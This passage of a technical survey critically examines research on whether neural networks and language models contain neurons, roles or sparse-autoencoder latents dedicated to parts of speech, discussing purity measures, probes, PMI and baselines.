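(For nouns, the printed counts give 0.966.)

Each share is the fraction of a class's tokens that fell in its "expected" cluster, so it measures class coverage rather than cluster purity. Because the expected cluster is the one that received most of the class's tokens, no share can be below one half when there are two clusters. The 0.615 for adverbs is 8 of 13 tokens, and the lowest possible share was 7 of 13.

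We can also calculate purity from the counts. About 98% of the words in the noun-like cluster belong to the noun-like classes, and 91% of those in the verb-like cluster belong to the verb-like classes. Purity is much lower for single parts of speech. Nouns make up 59% of the first cluster, and prepositions and conjunctions make up 64% of the second. The network clearly distinguishes two groups of words, each broader than a single word class. A simple rule based on the previous word might reproduce much of this distinction, since a noun-like word usually follows an article, and a verb or preposition often follows a noun.

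For k = 10, Huang and colleagues inspected the first 100 captions by hand:

| Cluster | What its words are |
|---|---|
| 2 | only first words of captions |
| 3 | only second words of captions |
| 9 | 90% determiners, 10% nouns |
| 7 | 88% nouns, 9% adjectives |
| 1 | 54% nouns, 43% determiners |
| 5 | 50% determiners, 19% nouns, 15% prepositions |
| 4 | 72% spatial prepositions, 19% other prepositions |
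| 0 | 64% prepositions, 16% full stops, 14% verbs |
| 6 | 59% prepositions, 14% full stops |
| 8 | 37% verbs, 36% prepositions, 20% full stops |

Clusters 2 and 3 depend only on a word's position. Cluster 2 contains every first word and no others. Since the first word is always a determiner, cluster 2 has a purity of 1.00 for determiners, higher than the 0.90 of cluster 9. A search that ranked clusters by purity would put this position cluster first.

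Cluster 9 is the better candidate for a determiner unit because it covers later positions. However, it may largely be a unit for "a", since indefinite articles outnumber definite ones by nine to one after the first word in these captions. No cluster consists mainly of verbs. The smaller proportions in the table are rough because the captions average only eight or nine words, so the ten clusters share roughly a thousand tokens.

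### Why more clusters look purer

Huang and colleagues also plotted the unbinding vectors of 1,000 words, which had 17 different part-of-speech tags. They report that the space can be divided into 17 regions in which, on average, 76.3% of the words share a tag. To judge this figure, we need to know what a poor division would score.

The usual definition of cluster purity gives each cluster the label of its most common class and counts the words that match:

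cluster purity = (1/N) Σₖ (number of words of the most common class in cluster k),

where N is the number of words. Splitting a cluster can never lower this score. Take a cluster of six nouns and four verbs, which has a purity of 0.6. If each half gets three nouns and two verbs, purity stays at 0.6. If one half gets five nouns and a verb and the other a noun and three verbs, it rises to 0.8, even if the split was pure luck. With 1,000 clusters of one word each, purity would be perfect.

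Purity is lowest when a single cluster contains every word. Of the 1,000 plotted words, 360 were nouns, so calling every word a noun would be right 36% of the time. The 76.3% score is about 40 points above that minimum. A random division into 17 similar-sized regions would score slightly more than 36%, because some regions would have a larger majority of one tag by chance. Shuffling the tags among the words many times and recalculating purity would give the exact baseline. On the captions of all 5,000 test images, the two-cluster division has a purity of 0.61 by this definition, against a baseline of 0.42.

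The 76.3% average may also weight every region equally, in which case a pure region of three words counts as much as one with 300 nouns. Huang and colleagues do not explain how they drew the regions. If they used the tags, the result is no stronger evidence than a successful probe.

In *Attentive Tensor Product Learning*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2018) trained a related network to repeat sentences, then trained a part-of-speech tagger on each word together with the network's unbinding vector for it. The tagger's accuracy was 97.3% and 97.4% on two sections of the Penn Treebank, compared with 97.2% and 97.3% for the Stanford tagger. Most of that accuracy could come from the word alone, since a word's most frequent tag is right about 92% of the time. Testing the same tagger without the vectors would have shown how much they add.

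### Mutual information between roles and tags

Tang, Smolensky and de Sa (2018), in *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations*, returned to a list of roles but made it much longer. They also reduced each filler to a single number, the weight of its role, so the network's state is a weighted sum of role vectors. At every word, the network computes these weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. They trained versions with 256 to 2,048 roles on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether the first sentence implies the second.

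To compare roles with word classes, Tang and colleagues recorded the role with the highest weight at each word and the word's automatic tag. They then calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each role and tag. The standard formula is

PMI(role, tag) = log [ P(role, tag) / (P(role) × P(tag)) ].

PMI is zero if the role and the tag occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. For example, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 tokens are determiners, and that one role has the highest weight on 500 tokens, 400 of them determiners. With logarithms to base 2,

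PMI = log₂ [ 0.04 / (0.05 × 0.10) ] = log₂ 8 = 3.

The 8 is also the role's purity of 0.80 divided by the base rate of 0.10. PMI is therefore the logarithm of lift, and it favours rare classes in the same way. If only ten of the tokens were interjections, a role that had the highest weight on just two tokens, both interjections, would have a PMI of about 10. With up to 2,048 roles to choose from, some such matches are likely.

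Tang and colleagues considered a tag to have a dedicated role if its highest PMI exceeded the second highest by at least 0.5. Seven of the 17 tags passed:

| Tag | Highest PMI | Second highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 7.37 | 5.83 | 1.54 |
| Noun | 7.23 | 5.84 | 1.39 |
| Verb | 7.22 | 6.28 | 0.94 |
| Proper noun | 7.27 | 6.47 | 0.80 |
| Interjection | 7.13 | 6.46 | 0.67 |
| Determiner | 6.06 | 5.41 | 0.65 |
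| Particle | 7.54 | 6.91 | 0.63 |

The values are too high for the standard formula. Lift cannot exceed 1 / base rate, so even with base-2 logarithms, a value of 7.23 for nouns would require fewer than one token in 150 to be a noun. Tang and colleagues do not give their formula, so they may have used another scale.

The gaps between PMIs for the same tag are more useful, because subtracting one PMI from the other cancels the tag's base rate. If the scale is an ordinary base-2 logarithm apart from a constant, the top noun role is about 2.6 times as pure as the runner-up, and the top determiner role is about 1.6 times as pure as its runner-up. Tang and colleagues connect the larger gaps for nouns and verbs with the task, in which content words matter most.

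But a gap is a strange requirement for a word-class role. If a network divided the determiners evenly between two perfectly pure roles, the gap would be zero and the determiner tag would fail. Each of the ten tags that failed may therefore have either no good role or several.

### Pairs of roles on top of BERT

*HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer Across NLP Tasks* (Moradshahi, Palangi and colleagues, 2019) introduces HUBERT, which adds a role-and-filler layer to the language model BERT. The layer had 35 roles and 50 symbols. Trained on MNLI, HUBERT reached 84.30% accuracy, about the same as BERT's 84.15%.

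HUBERT often spreads a word's attention over several roles, so Moradshahi and colleagues treated each word's two highest-attention roles as a single combined role. They merged similar tags into 21 groups, counted how often each pair of roles occurred with each group, and showed the counts in a coloured chart. One pair occurs almost only with nouns, and another is associated with sentence-final punctuation. A third occurs mainly with nouns, verbs and adjectives, and a fourth occurs with nearly all tags.

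The chart supports a noun pair, but without numbers it is hard to say how good the pair is. Even ignoring order, 35 roles can form 595 pairs, so a few clean pairs are less surprising than a few clean roles would be among 35. Moradshahi and colleagues also remark that their 35 roles nicely match the 36 part-of-speech tags in the data. This means little, because they fixed the number of roles before training and the chart does not show one role per tag.

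The new layer receives BERT's final output, which already reflects the whole sentence. A noun pair may therefore come from a distinction that BERT made before anyone added roles.

### Roles in a summarizer

The TP-Transformer has roles inside every layer. *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with 50 roles per layer. Eight parallel parts of the layer, called heads, each select from these roles, and the eight selections together form the word's role vector. In over 90% of cases, a head puts more than 0.98 of its attention on one role, so the roles are close to discrete. But 50 options for each of eight heads allow 50⁸ combinations, about 39 trillion.

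Jiang and colleagues did not look for word classes in single roles. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of the next word in a summary, using the role vectors, the fillers or the two bound together. The scores are F1, in percent:

| Layer | Roles | Fillers | Bound together | Ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 43.6 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
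| 3 | 50.4 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| 5 | 53.4 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| 6 | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |

The fillers predict the part of speech much better than the roles do in every layer, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that the roles encode grammar and the fillers encode meaning. This is partly because the network computes each role vector from the filler, so the roles cannot contain any information that the filler lacks. A probe on the roles measures how much of the filler's part-of-speech information remains after the choice among 50 options per head.

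Comparison with another task better supports a division of labour between roles and fillers. When the probes had to predict whether a name referred to a person, a place or an organization, the roles in the last layer scored 42.2 and the fillers 76.1. The roles trail the fillers by 34 points on names but only 18 on parts of speech, so they keep relatively more of the grammar. However, these results are for whole role vectors and don't identify a determiner role or a noun role.

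### Learning the roles of a finished network

All of these networks have roles built in. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) instead trained a second network, called ROLE, to imitate the encodings of an ordinary network. ROLE assigns each word one of 50 roles, binds words to roles and adds up the results. It learns the roles by itself, with a penalty that favours a single role per word.

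The ordinary network translated commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. When Soulos and colleagues replaced its encodings with ROLE's imitations, the network still produced the right actions for 94.83% of commands. With the best role scheme they wrote by hand, it did so for only 44%.

The learned roles mostly represent positions within a command. Role 8, for instance, goes to the last word before "after", whether that word is "left" or "twice". Role 30 instead detects a word, going to every "and" and to nothing else. The search could have found word classes, but the language of commands is tiny and needs little more than positions. ROLE gave no evidence of role structure in four networks that encode ordinary English sentences. For three of them, its error was of the same order as that of a scheme that ignores word order.

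### Roles supplied by the researcher

Two papers from August 2026 apply the same idea to large language models, but the researchers decide in advance which role each word has. For "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues specify that "spy" is the subject, "helped" the verb and "poet" the object. A fitting procedure then learns a vector for each word and each role, so that their bindings add up to the model's vector for the full stop. The procedure doesn't choose the roles, so a "verb" role in the result is not a discovery.

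A close fit does not confirm the role names either. With these three roles, the approximations for all seven models let a decoder recover every test sentence. But in sentences of this form the subject is always the second word and the object the fifth, so roles called "second word" and "fifth word" would fit equally well. When McCoy and colleagues varied the sentence structure, roles based on position fitted the full stops substantially better than roles based on syntax.

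Grammar mattered more in tasks that required the model to use it. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, roles such as "adjective of the subject" gave the closest approximation in tasks like turning active sentences into passive ones. McCoy and colleagues also edited the model's vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if "clever" described the lawyer rather than the doctor. Across 31 kinds of edit, including some in arithmetic and computer code, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

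The strongest evidence comes from combinations of word and role that were missing from the data used to fit the vectors, such as a word that appeared as an object but never as a subject. If the model had a separate code for every pair of word and role, the fit could not predict the missing pairs. For a sentence with four such pairs, guessing which word goes where would succeed once in 24 tries, and accuracy was far higher than that for all seven models. This shows that the models combine words and positions systematically, but not that they have a unit for nouns or determiners. Each edit also changes every number in the vector, so a role of this kind is not a single neuron.

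Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted subject, verb and object roles to six models, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The fit explained over 90% of the variation in three models designed to encode sentences, and over 60% in three language models. They then calculated a sparse autoencoder from the fitted vectors, without the usual training. It has one latent for each pair of word and role, such as "actor" as subject, and explains 96% of the variation in the models' vectors on average. Because each latent responds to one word in one position, a researcher who wanted a noun unit would have to add up the latents for all 77 occupations in both noun positions, so the grouping would again come from the researcher.

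## Finding word-class neurons in ordinary networks

Palangi and colleagues had only 20 roles to check, but ordinary networks have far more units to search. BERT has 9,984 candidate neurons, and the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B have 458,752. Researchers have narrowed these numbers down by comparing separately trained networks, reading the weights of a probe, restricting a probe to a few neurons, and testing neurons for a statistical association with a class. Most of this work concerns translation networks or language models that are small by 2026 standards, and dates from 2018 to 2023, though the Llama study is from November 2025.

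### Neurons that several networks share

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, searched for important neurons without using grammatical labels. They reasoned that separately trained networks learn similar things, so a neuron with close counterparts in other networks probably does something important. They trained 18 networks on United Nations documents, three to translate English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three only to copy English. They searched the 500 neurons in the top layer of each network's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence.

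The researchers ran the networks over the same text, recorded every neuron's activation on every word, and ranked the neurons of each network in four ways:

- Maximum correlation is a neuron's best match with any single neuron in any other network.
- Minimum correlation finds the best match in each of the other networks and keeps the lowest. If a neuron's best matches in three other networks are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its maximum correlation is 0.9 and its minimum correlation is 0.3.
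- Regression predicts the neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in another network, so it also finds information that the other network spreads over many neurons.
- SVCCA, a method for comparing whole networks, ranks directions (weighted sums of neurons) instead of single neurons.

The rankings were tested by setting neurons to zero during translation. In an English-Spanish network, zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only two or three.

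### Position against word identity

A high rank shows that a neuron matters but not what it responds to. Bau and colleagues therefore calculated how much of each neuron's variation the identity of the current word explains:

share explained = 1 − (average variance among tokens of the same word) / (variance among all tokens).

If a neuron always has the same activation on "the", the same activation on "of", and so on, the share is 100%. They did the same for the word's position in the sentence. This selection comes from their catalogue for an English-Spanish network:

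| Unit | Explained by position | Explained by word | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 464 | 92% | 10% | position |
| Neuron 260 | 0.7% | 94% | "and", "or", "well", "addition" |
| Neuron 228 | 0.4% | 96% | "'s", "the", "this", "on", "that" |
| Neuron 106 | 0.3% | 92% | "that", "this", "which", "the" |
| Neuron 317 | 1.5% | 83% | an opening bracket, "one", "a", "an" |
| Neuron 72 | 0.3% | 89% | "is", "was", "are", "become", "constitute", "represent" |
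| Neuron 133 | 0.1% | 87% | adjectives (F1 0.56) |
| Neuron 120 | 0.1% | 84% | plural nouns (F1 0.87) |
| Neuron 339 | 0.5% | 39% | a verb and the auxiliaries around it |
| Neuron 221 | 1% | 30% | the boundaries of noun phrases |
| SVCCA direction | 1.6% | 90% | "the" |
| SVCCA direction | 20% | 79% | "the", "this", "these", "those" |

None of the single neurons cleanly detects determiners. Neuron 228 responds to "the" and "this" but also to "on" and the possessive "'s", and Bau and colleagues label it "possibly determiners" in one list and "unknown" in another. The clearest determiner detector and the detector for "the" are both directions that combine many neurons, and the catalogue gives example words for them but no measurements of purity or coverage. The evidence for the plural-noun neuron is much stronger, although these networks build each word's representation from its letters, so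 the neuron may partly be detecting a final -s.

A word-class unit and a word detector can both have a high share for word identity. An ideal determiner unit, which is 1 on every determiner and 0 on everything else, would score close to 100%, because most words are either always or never determiners. Even "that", which is a determiner in only about a tenth of its uses in GUM, would lower the score by little more than one percentage point.

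The neurons with low shares in both columns depend on context. Neuron 221's activation is high on the first word of a noun phrase and negative on the words that follow, such as "Regional" in "the Regional Service Centre". Because English noun phrases often open with a determiner, a simple count by tag could make this look like a determiner neuron. Phrases without a determiner, such as "efficient information technology support", would show whether the neuron responds to determiners or to first words.

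The ranking method strongly affects which units are found. Of the top 20 neurons by minimum correlation, 13 track position, compared with four by maximum correlation. Regression and SVCCA mostly find units that track the current word. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few neurons to encode, while information about a word is spread over many.

The training task also seems to influence which grammatical features get their own neurons. One neuron in an English-Arabic network is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Its best counterparts in the three French networks have correlations with it of 0.48 to 0.69, ignoring the sign, compared with only 0.03 to 0.33 in the copying networks. Working out a verb's tense is less necessary for copying a sentence than for translating it.

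### Ranking by the weights of a probe

If tagged text is available, a researcher can start from the class instead. Dalvi and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), and Durrani and colleagues automated part of it and applied it to four language models: BERT, XLNet, ELMo, and a version of ELMo built as a Transformer. The procedure has four steps:

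1. Join the activations from all layers into one long list and train a linear probe to predict each word's tag.
2. For each tag, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights in the probe.
3. Take the top neurons for every tag and pool them, going further down each list until the pool has N neurons.
4. Train a new probe on the pool alone. Increase N by 1% of the network at a time until accuracy is within half a percentage point of the original probe's.

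The training objective in the first step includes a penalty called the elastic net:

loss = −Σ log P(correct tag) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw².

The term with absolute values pushes unimportant weights to zero, which keeps the list of neurons short. The squared term favours spreading weight across neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and their weights must add up to 2. If one neuron gets all the weight, Σw² is 4, and if each gets 1, it is 2, while Σ|w| is 2 either way. Without the squared term, the probe could give one of the neurons no weight, and that neuron would be missing from the ranking.

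To check the ranking, Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of the neurons and set the probe's other inputs to zero. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy in percent:

| Neurons kept | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Top 20% | 90 | 92 | 92 | 83 |
| Random 20% | 28 | 58 | 48 | 31 |
| Bottom 20% | 17 | 45 | 21 | 16 |

The top neurons clearly carry more of the information this probe uses. But part of the gap comes from the researchers choosing λ₁ and λ₂ with a score that increases with the difference between top and bottom neurons. The masking also affects only the probe, while the language model runs as usual, so the test cannot show whether the model depends on these neurons.

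The fourth step gave these minimum numbers of neurons:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic categories | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Detailed syntactic roles | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

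Parts of speech need far fewer neurons than detailed syntax does. Still, 400 neurons for 44 tags is about nine per tag, even if no neuron serves two tags, which is far from one neuron per word class. When accuracy could drop by about two percentage points instead of half a point, 153 to 250 neurons were enough.

The number of neurons needed also varies by tag. Interjections and the word "to" need few in all four models, while plural proper nouns need many. Durrani and colleagues explain this by contrasting closed classes with words that have several meanings. The explanation fits "to" well, since its tag only requires detecting one spelling. It fits interjections less well, because Universal Dependencies counts them as an open class. Interjections may need few neurons because they are rare. Errors on a rare tag add little to the loss, so the penalty leaves the tag with few large weights.

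### A good probe with a bad ranking

The usual evidence for a neuron ranking is that a probe does well with the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that this confuses how informative the chosen neurons are with how well the probe uses them. A strong probe with poorly chosen neurons can beat a weak probe with well-chosen ones.

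To separate the two, they combined each of two probes with several rankings. One probe was the linear probe, and the other came from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), who assumed that the activations for each label follow a bell curve. Their method first picks the single neuron that best predicts the labels, then repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most. It needs to train only once, because the bell-curve model makes it easy to leave neurons out. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that a small number of neurons was enough for most of their tasks.

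Antverg and Belinkov added a ranking that involves no probe. For each neuron it compares the mean activation q on words with different labels:

r = Σ |q(label) − q(other label)|,

summed over all pairs of labels. For determiners against everything else, r is just the difference between two averages. One weakness is that r does not take a neuron's overall spread into account, so a neuron with large, noisy activations can rank above a quieter one that separates the classes better.

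Antverg and Belinkov tested multilingual BERT on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half, as one would hope, taking the best neurons first gave better results than a random order, and reversing the order gave the worst results, whichever probe was used. In the rest, one probe with a random or even reversed order beat the other probe with its own best order. This group included most of the part-of-speech cases, and the bell-curve probe did better in them. They attribute this to memorisation, which is easiest for closed classes. Control tasks showed that the bell-curve probe memorises more than the linear one.

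The objection is therefore especially serious for word classes, but it does not undermine every result. The masking test by Durrani and colleagues compares different neurons in the same probe, so probe quality cannot explain the gap. Antverg and Belinkov also conclude that all three rankings generally place informative neurons above uninformative ones. However, the largest weights do not reliably identify the ten most important neurons, because with small sets, the linear probe was more accurate on neurons chosen by the bell-curve ranking than on those chosen by its own weights.

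They raise a second problem, which is that the neurons most useful to a probe are not always the ones the model itself uses.

### Probes with one neuron or a few

Gurnee and colleagues designed their method partly as a reply. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons, and with k = 1 it is simply a threshold on one neuron. Such a small probe has little capacity to memorise words. The method works as follows:

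1. Turn each tag into a yes-or-no question, such as "is this token a verb?".
2. Discard all but the neurons whose mean activation differs most between the two answers.
3. Find the best k of the remaining neurons. For small k, an exact optimisation method can prove that no other set of k would give the probe a lower loss.
4. Train a probe on those k neurons and measure purity, coverage and F1 on new text.

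The third step proves that the chosen set of neurons is the best one for that probe, not an approximation, which answers the objection about rankings. But the proof covers only neurons that survive the second step. That step would already have removed a neuron whose average is similar for both answers, even if the neuron is useful in combination with others.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their grammatical data came from the EWT treebank and included 16 parts of speech and 22 features such as plural number and past tense. Larger models represented occupations and programming languages in fewer neurons. The concentration of parts of speech hardly changed with model size, which suggests that even the smallest models represent them in much the same way.

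Two neurons in the largest model follow grammar closely but don't match the boundaries in the tag set. Neuron 7566 in layer 9, found in the search for verbs, has high purity but low coverage. It responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs or to past participles in certain positions. Neuron 8915 in layer 8, found in the search for passive verbs, has high coverage but low purity. It responds to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and to participles that modify a noun, such as "written" in "the book written by Ann". Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's categories will be the ones familiar to people.

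The results for different values of k can also be hard to interpret. If one neuron identifies determiners poorly but three together identify them well, each of the three may respond to a different part of the class, such as articles, pointing words or quantity words, or each may respond weakly to all determiners and to many other things. Checking which neurons are active together helps distinguish these cases, because in the first case a token will usually activate only one of the three.

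### Neurons that carry several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the phrase "prime factors", but on a wider range of text it responded to many unrelated phrases. In a search through ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words beginning "Schönhe", so someone who read only the strongest activations would have labeled it differently.

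Polysemantic neurons are unavoidable if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Combinations of neurons can still distinguish the features. For example, three neurons in a larger model all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other phrases. Those other phrases mostly differ between the neurons, so the sum of the three activations is high almost only for "social security".

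A neuron with high purity for a word class on a treebank may be less pure on other text. It could respond to determiners in news articles and also to some symbol in computer code, and a treebank of ordinary English would never show the second response. A large and varied corpus is a better test, even if a program has to tag it.

The results also depend on the kind of neuron studied. Gurnee and colleagues studied the values inside a feed-forward layer just after a nonlinear function has acted on each one separately, which gives some reason to expect each neuron to carry its own meaning. In a test with two-word phrases, the best single neurons identified the phrases better than the best of many random mixtures of neurons did. Durrani and colleagues used the outputs of whole layers. That reason does not apply there, because a Transformer could in principle work just as well if all the axes were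 rotated, so it is less surprising that they needed hundreds of neurons. Mixed meanings are also one reason to study sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons, as Bondielli and colleagues did.

### The current word and the next word

A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token at every position. A neuron that is active on "picked" may be responding to the verb (an input-side unit) or making a particular next word more likely (an output-side unit).

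GPT-2 Large has a well-studied example of an output-side neuron, number 892 in layer 31. When a text describes climbing an apple tree and stops just before naming what was picked, the model's top prediction is "an". With a lemon tree, it is "a". When researchers ran the lemon version but gave this one neuron the activation it had in the apple version, they recovered 50% of the difference between the scores for "an" and "a". Across about ten million tokens of varied text, the more active the neuron was, the more often the model predicted "an".

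Counting this neuron's activations by the part of speech of the current word would badly misdescribe it. In the apple-tree example it is active on "picked", so it would be counted as responding to a verb, although it promotes a determiner. Judged by the words it promotes, it is still closer to a unit for one word than to a determiner unit, because it promotes "an" at the expense of "a". Another neuron in the same model promotes both "though" and "however", which have similar meanings.

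Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the vectors the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary shows directly which words the neuron makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that are always active on the punctuation at the end of a sentence, and found that these neurons make most capitalised words more likely and most lower-case words less likely.

Detecting a word class is easy to confuse with predicting one, because the classes of neighbouring words are related. A neuron that responds to every determiner will also appear to predict nouns and adjectives, since these usually come next. To separate the two, a researcher could tabulate activations by both the current tag and the next tag. A determiner detector should be inactive on "need" in "we need water", while a neuron that promotes nouns should be active there.

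### Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for output-side neurons in Llama-3-8B. They truncated sentences from the British National Corpus and recorded the class of the next word. Many fragments can be followed by more than one class, so they had another model write ten continuations of each and kept a fragment only if the next word had the same class in all ten and in the original. The final set had 2,000 fragments followed by a noun, 2,000 by a verb, 500 by an adjective and 300 by an adverb. They used half of the fragments to find neurons and the other half to test those neurons.

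The search began with integrated gradients, a way of estimating how much a neuron contributes to a prediction. It scales the neuron's activation a from zero up to its actual value, here in ten steps, and measures at each step how sensitive the probability P of the predicted output is to the neuron:

contribution = (a / 10) × Σ (slope of P at activation ka/10), for k = 1 to 10.

For every fragment, the researchers kept the top 5% of neurons in each layer by contribution, about 700 out of 14,336. For each class, they took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often in this top 5%. Because the lists for the four classes overlap, this left 150 to 246 distinct candidates per layer, 6,623 in all.

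A neuron that contributes to every prediction would be on all four lists, so the next step was a chi-squared test. It compares the number of times O that a neuron was in the top group for each class with the number E expected if class made no difference:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

With four classes, a value above about 7.8 has a probability of less than 5% under chance. Here are two invented neurons, each in the top group for 400 of the 2,400 fragments:

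| | Noun | Verb | Adjective | Adverb | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 167 | 167 | 42 | 25 | |
| Neuron X | 250 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 72.6 |
| Neuron Y | 190 | 140 | 42 | 28 | 7.9 |

Both neurons pass the test, but Neuron Y is hardly a noun neuron, since nouns follow 48% of its fragments, compared with a base rate of 42%. The test can detect an association but is a poor measure of its strength.

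In the study, 5,228 candidates passed, about 1.1% of the model's feed-forward neurons. If class made no difference, around 330 would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so most of the associations are probably real. The exact number is less certain, because the researchers selected and tested the neurons on the same fragments. In layer 20, some of the selected neurons belong to one class and others to several. The study does not report purity or coverage for individual neurons.

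Saki Norouzi and colleagues then used 80% of the other half of the data to train a classifier for each layer to predict the next word's class, and the remaining 20% to test it. Each input was a list of ones and zeros recording which selected neurons were in the top group for that fragment. Average accuracy over the 32 layers was 0.84. It was around 0.75 in the first five layers and 0.92 in the last five. In the final layer, it was 0.90 or 0.91, depending on the type of classifier.

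As a baseline, always answering "noun" would give an accuracy of 0.42. A classifier that separated nouns from verbs perfectly but never recognised an adjective or adverb would get 0.83, almost the same as the study's average. But its F1, with all four classes counted equally, would be only about 0.46, compared with the study's average of 0.76, so the study's classifiers do recognise the smaller classes.

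Three features of the design make the accuracy less impressive. The researchers removed every fragment in which the next word's class was in doubt, so the remaining fragments are easy. A simple rule based on the last word might do well on them, but the study includes no such comparison. The classifier's inputs also depend on the model's own prediction, because they measure how much each neuron contributes to the model's predicted output. The classifier therefore learns which neurons support nouns when the model is already predicting one, which is easier than predicting the class from activations alone.

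In 31 of the 32 layers, the published scores are identical to two decimal places before and after the chi-squared filter. This is true even in the last layer, where the filter reduces 202 neurons to 97. That is odd, because removing half the inputs would normally change at least some of the scores, so the claim that 97 neurons are enough for 91% accuracy is less secure than the claim that 202 are.

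Finally, the researchers switched off all 5,228 neurons and checked how often the class of the model's next word changed:

| Original class | Noun | Verb | Adjective | Adverb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with the selected neurons off | 22.3% | 46.3% | 59.2% | 37% |
| Changed with random neurons off | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 0.85% |

The selected neurons clearly affect the output. But random neurons are a weak control, because most contribute little to any prediction, while the selected ones all contribute often. The 1,395 candidates that failed the chi-squared test would be a better comparison, since they also contribute often but have no significant link to a class. Switching off only the noun neurons and checking whether the network still predicts verbs would also show whether the effect is specific to a class.

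The study gives good evidence that thousands of neurons in a modern language model are statistically linked to the class of the next word, but much less evidence for individual noun or verb neurons.

### The same neurons in different languages

Multilingual models learn many languages with one set of neurons, so they may use the same neurons for plurals in French and in Spanish. Stanczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, tested this with a neuron-level probe on 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They found significant overlap between the neurons that matter in different languages. The amount of overlap depends on the category, how closely related the languages are, and how much text in each language the training data contained.

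Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in a middle layer of multilingual BERT by how much each neuron's average activation differs between singular and plural words. The top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 neurons in common. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13 (100 × 100 / 768).

The size of the overlap depends on the method, though. With the bell-curve ranking, the same researchers rarely found consistent neurons across languages. That ranking picks each neuron for the information it adds to those already chosen, so when several neurons carry the same information, it may pick one in Spanish and a different one in French. Little overlap between two such lists therefore does not prove that the languages use separate neurons.

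A high overlap can also mislead. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the overlap was at least as large as chance would predict for every pair of rankings, including those for different grammatical properties. Some neurons seem to be informative about many properties. To show that Spanish and French share neurons for number in particular, researchers should find a clearly larger overlap between Spanish number and French number than between, say, Spanish number and French gender.

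## Word classes in sparse autoencoder latents

A linear probe needed about 400 of BERT's neurons to predict parts of speech, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these mixed signals by rewriting a network's activations as a much longer list of latents, only a few of which are active for any one token. Bondielli and colleagues found a group of latents for each word class in LLaMA-3-8B, such as 4 for coordinating conjunctions and 81 for adjectives, rather than the ideal of one latent per class. Most of these groups are active on nearly all the words in their class, but also on many other words.

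### From activations to latents

If x is the list of a token's activations, the autoencoder first computes the latents f, then uses them to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

The autoencoder learns W, b, c and the directions v during training, and the function σ sets most of the latents to zero. Each latent has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as x, which it adds to the approximation x̂ whenever it is active. Training brings x̂ close to x while limiting how many latents can be active at once. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that without this limit, the autoencoder could just copy its input. One method of limiting the latents adds their sum to the training loss. Another, TopK, keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

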